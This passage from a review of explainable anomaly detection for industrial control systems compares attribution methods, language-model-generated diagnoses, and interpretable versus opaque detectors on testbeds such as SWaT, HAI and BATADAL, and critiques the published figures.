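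A single "smallest" counterfactual can therefore mislead in much the same way as an attribution. The whole list is more useful because the operator can see from it how wrong each instrument would have to be to explain the alarm by itself. If a portable meter confirmed the inflow to within 0.002 cubic metres a second, an error in the inflow reading could not account for the alarm alone. However, the listed values are not estimates of the true ones, because the search stops as soon as the score drops below the limit. If the inflow meter is at fault, the true inflow is about 0.033 cubic metres a second, not 0.04.

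In causal modelling, a counterfactual concerns the plant itself. Homaei and colleagues (2025) propose a twin that uses causal reasoning to find associations, predict the effects of interventions, and analyse counterfactuals. They argue that detectors based on correlation cannot separate causes from accidental associations, which leads to false alarms and poor diagnosis. A causal twin could estimate how high the water would now be if the operator had closed the inlet at minute 2. Lowering the inflow figure in the detector's input, by contrast, would silence the alarm without changing the water level. Operators may confuse the two results if an interface labels both "what if".

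### Generated text

A language model can turn a detector's output into sentences, and its answer depends on the material it receives. In *AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), the twin predicts each reading, and a classifier uses the readings, predictions and residuals to label any anomaly. The system stores the event with its time and label. One language-model agent then retrieves similar past events, another proposes a cause, and a third recommends a remedy. A supervisor agent combines their answers for the operator, who can also ask questions in ordinary language.

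To keep the agents from inventing causes, the researchers gave them a list of four anomaly types: a sudden spike, a gradual drift, a reading stuck at one value, and a replay of old readings, the trick Stuxnet used. Each entry has symptoms, possible causes and remedies. The sample entry for drift lists sensor ageing and calibration shift, but not tampering, as possible causes and gives recalibration as the remedy.

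The forged level reading in the tank example falls behind the true level by 0.10 m every minute. That matches the paper's mathematical definition of drift, a true value plus an error that grows steadily with time. A system that relied on the list's drift entry could fluently and confidently advise the operator to recalibrate the sensor while the tank was 5 minutes from overflowing. That advice would be faithful to both the classifier's label and the list. The researchers designed the list so that users can replace or extend it, and adding "deliberate falsification" to the drift entry would take a minute. The operator still would not know which cause applied, but would at least see that falsification was possible.

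Hasan and colleagues tested the system on weather-sensor readings with artificial anomalies, and report that dividing the work among agents improved diagnosis. The test was favourable because the anomalies were of the same four types as the entries on the list, whereas a plant will eventually produce an anomaly that nobody has listed.

*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) also uses a language model to interpret a twin's alarms after detection. The language model plays no part in raising alarms, so an error in its text can't make the detector miss an attack, but it can still lead the operator to the wrong valve.

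### Explanations built into twins

Most systems that combine a twin with explanations add an attribution method to a finished detector. *TwinExplainer*, an early example, used a neural network to forecast the next reading of each vehicle sensor. It flagged an anomaly when the difference between the forecast error and the errors made in training was unusually large. SHAP then showed mechanics how the channels contributed to a prediction.

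This design makes it somewhat unclear what SHAP was explaining. The paper gives the same output, 0.63, for its normal example and its abnormal one. Unless that is a mistake, the number SHAP divided among the channels did not distinguish the two cases, and the flag must have come from the later comparison of errors. A mechanic could not then learn from a breakdown of the forecast why the flag was raised. Neupane and colleagues presented the charts as a way to increase users' trust, but left evaluating the explanations to future work.

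Later projects moved closer to security. *Explainable digital twin–driven ensemble anomaly detection framework for cyber-physical infrastructure security* adds SHAP to a twin of a hydroelectric plant, and *Explainable and Adaptive Intrusion Detection in Digital Twin Environments* combines SHAP and LIME with a twin that mirrors networked devices. The hydroelectric study injected faults into its twin and compared the detector with two neural networks on accuracy, false-alarm rate and F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections. These are good measures of detection, but a system could score well on all of them even if its explanation for every alarm were wrong.

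The same caution applies to *Digital Twin-Enabled Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Using Explainable AI* (Kausar, 2025). Its system combines simulation models with data from networked industrial sensors and explains its detections to operators through SHAP values, counterfactuals and ordinary language. Kausar reports 95.3% accuracy and 78% fewer false positives than the state of the art. With the same reduction, the invented detector with 2,628 false alarms a year would still produce 578 a year, but an operator would notice the difference.

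Kausar credits the simulation models with reducing false positives, so the figure is evidence for the twin, not for the explanations. It is also unclear how far the results would apply to a working plant. Kausar describes the data as "real industrial datasets", but two of the three data sources in the paper's references are simulations, one of a chemical process and the other of a power grid. The stated application is predictive maintenance, where anomalies are not usually caused by an attacker trying to avoid detection.

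Almufarreh and colleagues tried using explanations to adjust a detector. They trained a random forest on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of synthetic network traffic, with no twin involved. SHAP and LIME showed that the model relied heavily on traffic volume and connection duration, and that many false positives were short connections carrying a lot of data. The researchers then used predefined rules, in place of human analysts, to adjust the alarm threshold and the handling of alerts based on these findings. They report that the false-positive rate fell from 18% to 6%.

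The starting false-positive rate of 18% does not fit the researchers' other results. Normal traffic made up 65% of the dataset, so that rate alone would misclassify 11.7% of all records and limit accuracy to 88.3%, but they report 95.3%. The precision and recall they give for the same model imply a false-positive rate of about 3%, so 6% would be an increase. A test set with far less normal traffic could explain the discrepancy, but the researchers say they kept the original class proportions for testing.

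Even if the reduction was real, the explanations may have contributed little to it. The researchers planned to compare results with no explanations, with explanations that led to no adjustments, and with explanations that guided adjustments, but they published only an overall result. An engineer can also reduce false positives by raising a threshold, using a set of labelled examples and no SHAP charts. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their method with this ordinary threshold tuning.

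The adjustment can also hide attacks, and the study did not measure recall before and after it. If the limit for the tank were 0.30 m instead of 0.20 m, the alarm for the forged level reading would come a minute later, and an attacker who kept the gap at 0.25 m would not set off an alarm.

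## Whether an explanation names the true cause

An explanation can be faithful to the detector and still point to the wrong part of the plant. Diagnostic correctness means that the explanation names what went wrong in the plant. An engineer looking for flaws in a detector needs faithful explanations, while the tank operator needs a correct diagnosis.

### Faithfulness and stability

Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, measure faithfulness by replacing a random set S of inputs with baseline values and recording how far the anomaly score falls. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall most when the replaced inputs had large shares. The measure is the correlation between the two over many random sets:

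faithfulness = corr( Σ φᵢ , f(x) − f(x_S) ),

where the sum runs over the inputs in S, φᵢ is the share of input i, f(x) is the original score, and f(x_S) is the score after the replacement. The best possible value is 1.

In the invented tank example with the forged level reading, SHAP assigned the whole 0.50 m to the inflow meter, which was working properly. The faithfulness of this explanation is 0.98, measured over the seven ways to replace one or more of the three readings with those of a balanced tank at low demand. An explanation that assigned the whole 0.50 m to the level sensor would be right about the plant, but its faithfulness would be −0.13. An engineer who used this measure to choose between the two would pick SHAP's explanation, and acting on it would flood the building.

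Jakubowski and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that agrees with both the detector and expert knowledge, but their formula tests only agreement with the detector. They applied it to eight detectors on simulated data from a steel-rolling mill, and SHAP scored highest on faithfulness for every detector. They also measured the explanations' stability, size and computation time. They did not check whether the explanations pointed to the right kind of anomaly, although they could have, because the simulation produced four known kinds, including a failing motor and extra friction on the rolls.

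Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. For an alarm x, Jakubowski and colleagues take the largest value of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over ten slightly altered copies x′, so a low value is good. SHAP did best in most cases. Counterfactuals did poorly, probably because the program searches for them partly at random. The formula can't measure how much LIME's answers vary between runs on the same alarm, since its denominator would be zero, but a tester can compare the top few entries from each run.

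Stability does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful or correct. A program that named the level sensor as the cause of every alarm would be perfectly stable. It would also be right whenever an attacker had forged the level reading, even though it never used the detector's calculation.

### Scoring a diagnosis

Testers can score a diagnosis only if they know the true cause, which they do if they staged the attack themselves. They rank the plant's sensors and actuators by the share of the alarm attributed to each, then find the position of the one they manipulated. Top-five accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the manipulated component is in the top five.

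Fung and colleagues introduced another measure, AvgRank, in their 2024 study of attributions. AvgRank divides the manipulated component's rank by the number of components and averages the result over all cases, so lower is better. In a plant with 51 components, tenth place counts as 10/51, or about 0.20. A random order would average about 0.51 and put the manipulated component in the top five about 10% of the time.

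Even a perfect rank wouldn't show whether someone had forged the reading or the sensor had broken.

### The 2024 comparison

Before 2024, attribution looked promising for industrial alarms. One team had reported correct results for eight of ten attacks, and another had tested two attacks. Fung and colleagues tested 156 manipulations. Forty-three came from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for experiments in Singapore, and 24 came from WADI, a similar testbed for water distribution. The other 89 came from a simulated chemical plant, where they shifted one sensor or actuator at a time by two, three or five standard deviations. When an attack manipulated several components at once, they scored each component separately.

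They used five detectors, all trained on normal operation. An autoregressive model (AR) predicts each reading from its own past, and PASAD measures how far each signal departs from its usual pattern. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that work as residual tests with a learned prediction. Each network predicts the next value of every reading from the last 50 time steps of all readings, and raises an alarm when the total error passes a limit.

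The simplest explanation ranks components by their prediction errors. Fung and colleagues compared these raw errors with eight attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. They also included LEMNA, a method similar to LIME but designed for security, and saliency maps, which use the network's gradients to estimate how strongly each input affects the error.

In a preliminary test, the researchers took data with no prediction error and changed one input, so that input alone caused the error that followed. The attribution methods (saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA) generally identified the changed input better than raw errors did. For the CNN on SWaT data, the changed input's average rank was 2.6 with SHAP and 16.4 with raw errors.

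On the actual manipulations, the order reversed. The table shows how raw errors performed at the moment of detection.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right component first | In top five | In top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.19 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.14 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.17 |
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.38 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.30 |

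These results are well above chance but far below what the earlier studies had suggested. For the three networks, the attribution methods did even worse, with an AvgRank between 0.19 and 0.22 for SHAP and around 0.24 for LEMNA. This may be partly because SHAP, LIME and LEMNA explain a single output, so the researchers had to apply them to the prediction for the reading with the largest error. If that reading was only a side effect of the attack, the explanation started from the wrong reading.

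AR and PASAD detected the most manipulations but gave the worst rankings, so a good detector may be a poor guide to the cause. The detection comparison slightly favors AR and PASAD over the networks, because they had a looser alarm limit. Each row also covers a different set of manipulations, because a detector's rankings count only for the manipulations that set off its alarm.

#### Timing

An alarm can come too early or too late for a good attribution. If it comes a few seconds after the attack starts, most of the 50 time steps the network uses are still normal. If it comes much later, the plant has reacted and many readings are unusual. In one SWaT attack on a chemical sensor, the GRU raised the alarm more than 100 seconds after the start, when other readings had also drifted. Of the CNN's 103 detections, 52 came within the first 50 time steps and 41 after at least 100, so only 10 came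 in between, when attributions tended to be most accurate.

Fung and colleagues then recomputed the attributions from data that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.25 to 0.11 for the CNN and from 0.24 to 0.08 for the GRU, making it the best method for all three networks. The researchers knew when each manipulation began, but an operator would not, so the result is more useful to an analyst who reviews stored data after an incident and can try several starting times. LEMNA worked about as well on manipulations that the CNN had missed, so the analyst could use it even for a period without an alarm.

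#### Type of attack

Even with this ideal timing, accuracy depended heavily on what the attacker manipulated. Raw errors worked better for sensors, with an AvgRank of about 0.16 for the networks, than for actuators, where it exceeded 0.30. LEMNA scored about 0.08 for sensors and 0.03 for actuators with a continuous range of settings, such as valves that can be partly open. For actuators with only a few settings, such as on and off, it scored between 0.25 and 0.29. The researchers suggest that attribution methods do badly on these actuators because they treat the settings as continuous numbers. Small manipulations were harder to attribute than large ones, and LEMNA's AvgRank rose from about 0.07 to 0.25 when an attack manipulated several components at once.

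Gradual manipulations were harder still. In five simulated cases, the researchers compared a sudden false value with one that the attacker approached slowly. The CNN took 1,232 seconds on average to detect the gradual version, compared with 200 for the sudden one. LEMNA's AvgRank at detection was 0.12 for the sudden version and 0.55 for the gradual one, which is no better than a random order. The AvgRank of raw errors rose only from 0.08 to 0.15. Five cases are limited evidence, but the attack in the tank example is also gradual, since the forged level falls a little further behind every minute.

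#### Combining methods

Because raw errors and attribution methods failed on different attacks, Fung and colleagues combined them. For a sensor, they added the normalized raw error, saliency and LEMNA scores. For an actuator, they multiplied the saliency and LEMNA scores by a weight β before adding them. The combination outperformed each method used alone, including at realistic timings. It did best with β = 2.5 and data from 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, a delay the tank operator could tolerate.

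The researchers roughly estimate that, for the LSTM on SWaT, a list of ten components would omit the right one in about 20% of cases with the best combination, compared with 40% with raw errors at detection. They appear to have chosen β using the same manipulations they tested it on, which may make the result look better than it is, although the best values of β were similar for all three plants.

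### How one manipulation disturbs many readings

One false reading can soon produce many accurate but unusual ones. Suppose an attacker freezes the tank's level reading at a low value, and a controller responds by opening the inlet valve. The inflow rises and the tank upstream drains. The inflow meter and the upstream level gauge are both accurate, but they now show abnormal values for that time of day. The frozen reading may be one the tank shows every morning. A ranking by deviation could therefore put both accurate instruments above the false one, even though the alarm was correct.

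The detector's calculation can spread the disturbance too. Each network in the 2024 study predicts every reading from all the others, so one forged input can distort the predictions for accurate sensors before any water has moved. AR and PASAD avoid this by treating each signal separately. But they also ignore the relations between signals, which Fung and colleagues think is why they so often pick out components that are only responding to the attack.

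*ShaTS* (2025), which adapts SHAP to time series, includes a case from SWaT in which the attacker manipulated a valve. SHAP ranked a flow meter first and ShaTS ranked a level sensor first, and neither put the valve in its top three. A valve changes the flow and then the level, so both instruments were probably measuring real effects of the manipulation. Both methods did give the largest share of the attribution to the correct stage of the plant, which would at least send the operator to the right area.

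The same case shows that a test can score a wrong answer as correct. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports 94.3% attribution accuracy for a twin with a causal model, against 67.8% for the best alternative. In one of its examples, attack 1 on SWaT, it treats the level sensor as the manipulated component and counts its method's choice of that sensor as a success. *ShaTS* lists the valve as the target of attack 1. Unless the two papers number the attacks differently, one of them names the wrong target. If the error is in the paper on causal twins, its method mistook an effect for the cause and the mistake was scored as correct.

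### Methods since 2024

Several later methods try to take the connections between components into account. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, use a factorization machine, a formula that includes pairs of inputs as well as single ones:

ŷ = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ.

The last sum covers all pairs of components. Each component has a short list of numbers, v, and the product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ gives the strength of the interaction between components i and j. A program fits the formula around the alarm, as LIME does.

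On the eight detected SWaT attacks that manipulated several components, the new method had an AvgRank of 0.15, compared with 0.19 for SHAP and 0.20 for LEMNA. Over all detected SWaT attacks, it did worse than both, at 0.34 compared with 0.29 and 0.30. The overall figure matters more because an operator doesn't know in advance how many components an attacker has manipulated. Avdalović and colleagues followed the detector settings of the 2024 study, so their work comes closest to repeating it among these later papers. The poor results for SHAP and LEMNA agree with the earlier finding. But they left out raw errors, the simple method that had beaten both at the time of detection.

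Other researchers build the physical connections between components into the detector. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, describes a sparse graph that links only physically connected components. KASTEL reports detection comparable to the best alternatives and says the design makes attribution possible, but gives no figure for how often the attribution is right. Removing impossible links should narrow down where an attack could have begun, but it can't by itself identify the origin, because the disturbance spreads along the remaining links.

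In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) use a network that learns which connections to weight most heavily, and treat these "attention" weights as clues to possible causes. They also report earlier researchers' objection that weights learned purely from data need not match the physical causes and may mislead operators. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) applies another graph-based method to a SWaT attack that froze a tank's level reading, and finds that the explanation fits the intuitive chain of cause and effect. This is encouraging, but people who already know the answer can find an intuitive chain for many rankings.

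#### Comparing with similar normal moments

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, change the baseline instead. To find the share of one sensor, their method looks for normal periods in which the *other* sensors behaved much as they do now. It then inserts this sensor's readings from those periods and records how far the score falls:

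φⱼ = average of [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j replaced) ],

where W is the recent stretch of data and the average covers the three most similar normal periods. This is meant to avoid the impossible combinations of readings that SHAP can create.

For the tank, an exact version of this method would assign the whole 0.50 m gap to each of the three instruments. In normal operation, the recorded flows go with a rise of 0.60 m, and replacing the reported rise with that figure removes the gap. The recorded outflow and the reported rise normally go with an inflow of about 0.033 cubic metres a second, and replacing the recorded inflow with that figure also removes the gap. The same is true of the outflow. This answer is less decisive than SHAP's but more accurate, because the three readings aren't enough to identify the false one. A second meter on the inlet pipe would help, since an inflow figure adjusted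 to fit the forged level would then contradict the second meter.

On SWaT, the best version of the method placed 54% of the manipulated components in its top three and 69% in its top ten, compared with 39% and 60% for *ShaTS*. A standard version of SHAP placed only 5.5% in its top three, slightly below the 5.9% expected from ranking the 51 components at random. SHAP did much better than chance in the 2024 study, so its poor result here may be due more to how the researchers set it up than to SHAP itself, and the tenfold improvement over it is weak evidence for the new method.

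Mishra and colleagues also did not compare their method with raw errors. The rough SWaT figures from the 2024 study imply that ranking components by raw error puts the right one in the top ten about 60% of the time, so the gain over raw errors may be modest. That figure is not strictly comparable with theirs, because they averaged over whole attacks instead of scoring the moment of the alarm. They also tested their method on data from a working blast furnace, where they say it consistently found the sensors behind anomalies that they had inserted or experts had labelled.

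### Generated text

A language model can write fluently even when its diagnosis is wrong, so good wording is not evidence that the diagnosis is right. An explanation based on SHAP's result for the forged level could quote the 0.50 m accurately and still send the operator to the wrong instrument.

Designers can reduce the risk by making the model cite listed evidence, such as readings, log entries and maintenance records. A separate program can then check that each cited entry exists and that the numbers match, which would catch a maintenance visit the model made up. It is harder to check whether the entries support the conclusion, or whether the model has left out one that contradicts it. The attacker may also have supplied some of the evidence. A sentence that correctly cites the forged level reading would pass the program's check and still be false.

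Fung, Avdalović, Mishra and their colleagues all scored rankings, and good results for rankings don't carry over to text written from them. Hasan and colleagues tested generated diagnoses, but only for types of anomaly already on their system's list.

To score generated text against known causes, testers would have to extract every component and cause it mentions and penalize the wrong causes. Otherwise, a paragraph that mentioned all four explanations for the tank alarm would get full credit because it included the true one. Running the model several times would show whether its answer was stable, but a model can repeat the same mistake.

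### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would use alarms with known causes, including broken sensors, leaks and errors in the twin as well as attacks. It would also include false alarms. Avdalović and colleagues removed false alarms before scoring, and Fung and colleagues scored only manipulations. But if one alarm in thousands is real, nearly every explanation an operator reads will be for a false alarm. A ranking always puts some component first, even when nothing is wrong, and these studies don't show how convincing the ranking looks in that case.

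When different causes produce identical readings, as in the pairs that Ma and colleagues built, the right answer is that the readings can't show which cause is the true one. The test should credit that answer and count a confident guess as an error, even if the guess happens to be right.

The explanation should use only the data available when the operator needs it, and should not rely on knowing when the attack began. Researchers should fix the settings on one plant and test them on another, and include raw errors and a random order for comparison. They should report results separately for gradual attacks, on-off actuators and attacks on several components, because an attacker who knows the method's weaknesses will choose one of those. They should also publish the list of true causes so that others can find mistakes like the apparent one about SWaT's first attack.

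A digital twin could make such a test cheaper, because researchers can flood a simulated building as often as they like and always know the cause. But if they used the same model to stage the attacks and to explain them, the test wouldn't show whether the explanations are still correct when the model is wrong about the real plant. They would have to stage at least some of the attacks on real pumps and tanks.

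## Intelligence: whether interpretable detectors detect less

If operators can follow a detector's own steps, they don't need a post-hoc explanation that might not match those steps. People who choose an opaque detector usually do so because they believe it detects more. A neural network can combine dozens of readings in ways that no engineer would think to write down, so it might detect an attack that breaks no written rule. If opaque detectors do detect more, a plant that insists on an interpretable model will miss more attacks or raise more false alarms.

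### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that more accurate models need not be less interpretable. As an example of the opposite belief, she cites a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows the accuracy of learning methods falling as their explainability rises. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units.

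According to Rudin, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables whose columns measure something recognisable, such as a person's age or a tank's level. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, and its most accurate models used only a few meaningful features. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

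Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Plant data fall between her two cases. Each sensor measures something recognisable, but an attack may show only in the way many readings change together over several minutes. The models in her examples could also learn from records of real failures and arrests, whereas most plants have few or no recorded attacks. Her argument therefore has to be tested on attack detectors before we can know whether it holds for them.

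### A decision tree against a neural network

An older study of malware seems to support the case for opaque detectors. In *Hardware-Assisted Malware Detection using Explainable Machine Learning*, Pan, Sheldon and Mishra ran 367 harmful and harmless programs on a circuit board and recorded signals inside the processor. They compared their recurrent neural network, which reads the signals in order and carries information forward, with the decision-tree and random-forest versions of an earlier system. On one family of malware, the tree was 62.7% accurate, the forest 76.9% and the network 91.4%. The false-positive rates were 31.6% for the tree, 25.9% for the forest and 3.4% for the network.

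Besides being more complex, the network could analyse the order of events, which the tree and the forest could not. Pan and colleagues attribute the false positives to this limitation, because botnet malware runs some of the same commands as harmless programs and only the context tells them apart. A forest is also hard to interpret, yet it did almost as badly as the tree on harmless programs. The order of events therefore probably mattered more than opacity, and a tree whose inputs summarised recent events might have closed some of the gap.

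Pan, Sheldon and Mishra trained their own decision tree in a longer version of the work, *Hardware-Assisted Malware Detection and Localization using Explainable Machine Learning*, and concluded that the tree needed less hardware but the neural network was more accurate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024) criticises this longer version for not comparing how interpretable the results were. In another hardware study, *Comprehensive Efficiency Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms for Developing Hardware-Based Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (2022), a decision tree performed best, with 91.2% accuracy, though the study describes neural networks as generally more accurate.

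### Simple detectors on water-plant data

More recently, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on the normal operation of the SWaT water-treatment testbed. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged data that belongs to an attack) and recall (the share of attack data that the detector flags). The table shows six of the 11, and its last column gives the worst result after the researchers contaminated the training data.

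| Detector | What raises the alarm | F1 | Attack data missed | Largest F1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network fails to reproduce the last 30 readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Similar past readings are unusually sparse | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours | The fifth most similar past reading is far away | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| Principal components | A few weighted sums fail to reproduce the readings | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
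| Histograms | Individual readings are rare | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | Random cuts quickly separate the reading from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

The detectors that were harder to interpret were not consistently more accurate on these data. A neural network scored highest, but its lead over the local outlier factor was 0.005, less than the local outlier factor's variation between runs. The nearest-neighbour detector scored only 0.033 below the network, and an engineer can question its alarms by looking up the past readings it used for comparison. Isolation forest, which is hard to follow because it uses 100 random trees, scored lowest of the six.

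The histogram detector is probably the easiest to understand, since it checks how unusual each reading is by itself. In the invented tank example, the two flows and the slowly rising level are each ordinary but don't fit together, so a histogram would miss the forgery that the mass balance catches. An interpretable detector can therefore do badly simply because its designer left out the relevant physics.

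The comparison was somewhat uneven. Ozbek and colleagues tried 216 configurations of the LSTM autoencoder but left most of the simpler detectors at or near their default settings, which favours the autoencoder. However, they tested the autoencoder on later stretches of data and the simpler detectors on a random split. A random split can put neighbouring moments in both the training and test sets, which favours the simpler detectors. The true gap could therefore be wider or narrower than the reported one.

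Contamination changed the ranking much more than complexity did. An attack can end up in an archive of "normal" data if somebody forgets to label it or misjudges when it started. Randomly adding attack data equal to 1% of the normal training data cut the autoencoder's F1 to about 0.440 and nearest neighbours' to 0.335. Principal components lost at most 0.045 at any contamination level tested, up to 10%. The nearest-neighbours result shows that simplicity alone gave no protection, but simplicity could make contamination easier to find. An engineer who looked up the closest match for a missed attack might find another attack filed as normal.

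### A twin made of written rules

In *Detect First, Explain Later*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) compared a twin that uses written rules with two learned detectors. The twin works like this:

1. Engineers write constraints that the plant should satisfy. For example, net inflow should match the change in a tank's level, opening a valve should increase the flow, and no reading should change faster than a set rate.
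2. At each time step, every constraint produces a score sᵢ(t) for how badly the readings violate it. The twin keeps the highest, S(t) = max sᵢ(t).
3. It takes the highest value of S over a window of the last 30 steps.
4. If that value reaches a threshold, the twin raises an alarm.
5. A memory records which constraints failed, for how long and in which part of the process.
6. A language model, GPT-5-mini, turns this record into a short text that cites the constraints by number. It can't change the score or the alarm.

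Before counting alarms, the program merges those separated by short gaps and discards any shorter than about five to eight steps. The researchers call the method training-free because no model learns from data. But they did use normal data to set the threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the same rate as the hypothetical detector that raised seven false alarms a day.

The comparison detectors were an isolation forest and an autoencoder, both trained on normal data. The test data came from HAI, an industrial testbed with several connected processes, and BATADAL, a water distribution system. The table reports window-level precision and recall.

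| Data | Detector | Event recall | False-alarm events | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAI | Twin | 0.566 | 4 per file, 20 in all | 0.633 | 0.399 | 0.482 |
| HAI | Isolation forest | 0.980 | 328 | 0.044 | 0.916 | 0.084 |
| HAI | Autoencoder | 1.000 | 723 | 0.056 | 0.813 | 0.104 |
| BATADAL | Twin | 0.600 | 21 | 0.129 | 0.247 | 0.170 |
| BATADAL | Isolation forest | 1.000 | 127 | 0.229 | 0.743 | 0.350 |
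| BATADAL | Autoencoder | 0.600 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.112 | 0.199 |

On HAI, the twin missed over 40% of the attacks but raised far fewer false alarms, though the gap is smaller than the paper makes it look. Kampourakis and colleagues compare the twin's 4 false alarms with 328 and 723, but the 4 is an average over five files (0, 5, 9, 2 and 4), while they describe the other two figures as totals across all files. If that description is right, the isolation forest's 328 false alarms are about 16 times the twin's total of 20, not 82 times.

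The paper also gives two sets of results for the twin on HAI that can't both come from the same run. In one, the precision over all files is 0.236, but in the other, the lowest precision for any single file is 0.339. Overall precision can't be lower than the lowest precision among the files it combines. The count of 20 false alarms comes from the more favourable set, so it may be too low.

#### What the memory does

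The researchers also tested the twin without its memory, judging each moment by itself, and it detected no attacks in either dataset. They conclude that the twin must accumulate weak evidence over time. But taking the maximum score in a window does not accumulate evidence. If the score stays at 0.5 for a whole attack and the threshold is 0.6, the maximum is still 0.5 and raises no alarm, whereas a cumulative test such as CUSUM could eventually raise one.

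The rule about short alarms might explain the result instead. Taking the maximum over 30 steps turns a one-step violation into an alarm of about 30 steps. Without the window, the same violation would produce a one-step alarm, which the program would discard as too short. If this rule applied to both versions, the twin without memory may have detected some attacks and then discarded the alarms. The memory may also affect the score in a way that the published formulas leave out.

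#### BATADAL

The ranking changed on BATADAL. The autoencoder matched the twin's event recall with 2 false alarms instead of 21, and the isolation forest detected every attack. But the researchers had reused the constraints from HAI without adapting them, while the other two detectors had been trained on BATADAL's normal data. The result therefore shows how well HAI's rules work at another plant, not how well a twin with rules for BATADAL would do. A constraint about tanks and valves can apply to both plants, but the size of a normal deviation may differ.

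#### The explanations

Kampourakis and colleagues checked the generated text only by reading it. They found it generally agreed with the constraints it cited, and its wording tended to be less confident when the evidence was weak. Their example describes a persistent mismatch between flow and tank level and a valve or pump whose state did not fit the readings, and it suggests a possible attack on the integrity of the process. No operator used the explanations, and nobody scored them against the true causes. The researchers say existing datasets lack the labels needed for that scoring.

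On BATADAL, some alarms would have had no text, because the language model runs only when the score reaches 0.60 and the alarm threshold was 0.25. An operator would still have the violated constraint, which is arguably the more useful explanation, since the text can add only an interpretation of it.

### Crisp and fuzzy rules in HySecTwin

An attacker can evade a strict rule by staying just inside it. *HySecTwin* (Holmes, Moshin and colleagues, 2026) adds graded rules to a twin to address this. Its co-authors include Sarker and Janicke, who proposed CyberAIT.

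HySecTwin first uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary for devices, their states and the relations between them, to turn raw messages into statements such as "this command was unauthorised". Crisp rules then raise an alert if all their conditions hold. Fuzzy rules give each condition a degree of truth between 0 and 1, combine the degrees into a score, and raise an alert when the score reaches a limit. On the tank, a gap of 0.15 m would stay below the crisp limit of 0.20 m, but a fuzzy rule could count it as "fairly large", combine it with a slightly late valve response, and raise an alert. The operator could still trace that alert, but would have to accept the rule writer's definition of "fairly large".

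The testbed was a smart lighting system with light, temperature and humidity sensors. Holmes and colleagues based the attacks on campaigns in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, including the Dragonfly 2.0 campaign against critical infrastructure. The attacks sent unauthorised commands to a lamp, altered settings, and falsely reported whether a lamp was on. One rule flagged a lamp reported off in poor light, because the system would normally switch it on. That rule might also raise a false alarm when someone turned off the lights to show slides.

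Adding fuzzy rules cut the detection time from 45.67 to 38.12 milliseconds for one campaign and from 52.34 to 41.08 for another. The second reduction, which the paper's abstract reports as "up to 21.5%", is about 11 milliseconds. That might matter to a program that reacts automatically, but no operator would notice it. The researchers tested four campaigns with the combined rules but published detection times for only two.

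The speed figures also don't show whether fuzzy rules detect more attacks, which was the reason for adding them. Holmes and colleagues report no event recall or false-alarm rate, and they did not compare their system with a learned detector. They write that crisp rules catch obvious violations with no false positives, but they did not measure this. They call the alerts explainable because each one refers to the rules behind it, but nobody judged whether the explanations were clear or useful. HySecTwin is evidence that a twin can apply such rules quickly, but it does not establish whether interpretable detectors detect less.

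### How the choice of measure picks the winner

If an owner cares only about event recall and false alarms, none of the three detectors dominates another on HAI, because each step up in recall brings more false alarms. On BATADAL, the autoencoder dominates the twin because it has the same recall and fewer false alarms. This changes if the owner also counts interpretability or the share of attack windows detected, where the twin leads by 24.7% to 11.2%. Since adding a criterion can keep almost any design that does well on it from being dominated, an owner should choose the criteria before looking at the results.

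The twin has the highest F1 on HAI but the lowest on BATADAL. The autoencoder has the highest event recall on HAI, and the isolation forest has the highest on BATADAL. But a detector can get high event recall by raising many alarms, because an alarm counts as correct if it overlaps an attack at any point. The precision and recall on HAI imply that the isolation forest flagged about 21 windows for every window that contained an attack. With that many alarms, some would overlap attacks by chance.

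The results on HAI do not show that interpretability caused the lower recall, because they cover only one alarm setting per detector. The researchers set the twin's threshold to keep false alarms low, but set the isolation forest's based on the expected share of anomalies. A fairer test would raise the isolation forest's threshold until it made 20 false alarms, as the twin did, and then compare how many attacks each detector caught. Urbina and colleagues compared their two residual tests in a similar way, across a range of limits.

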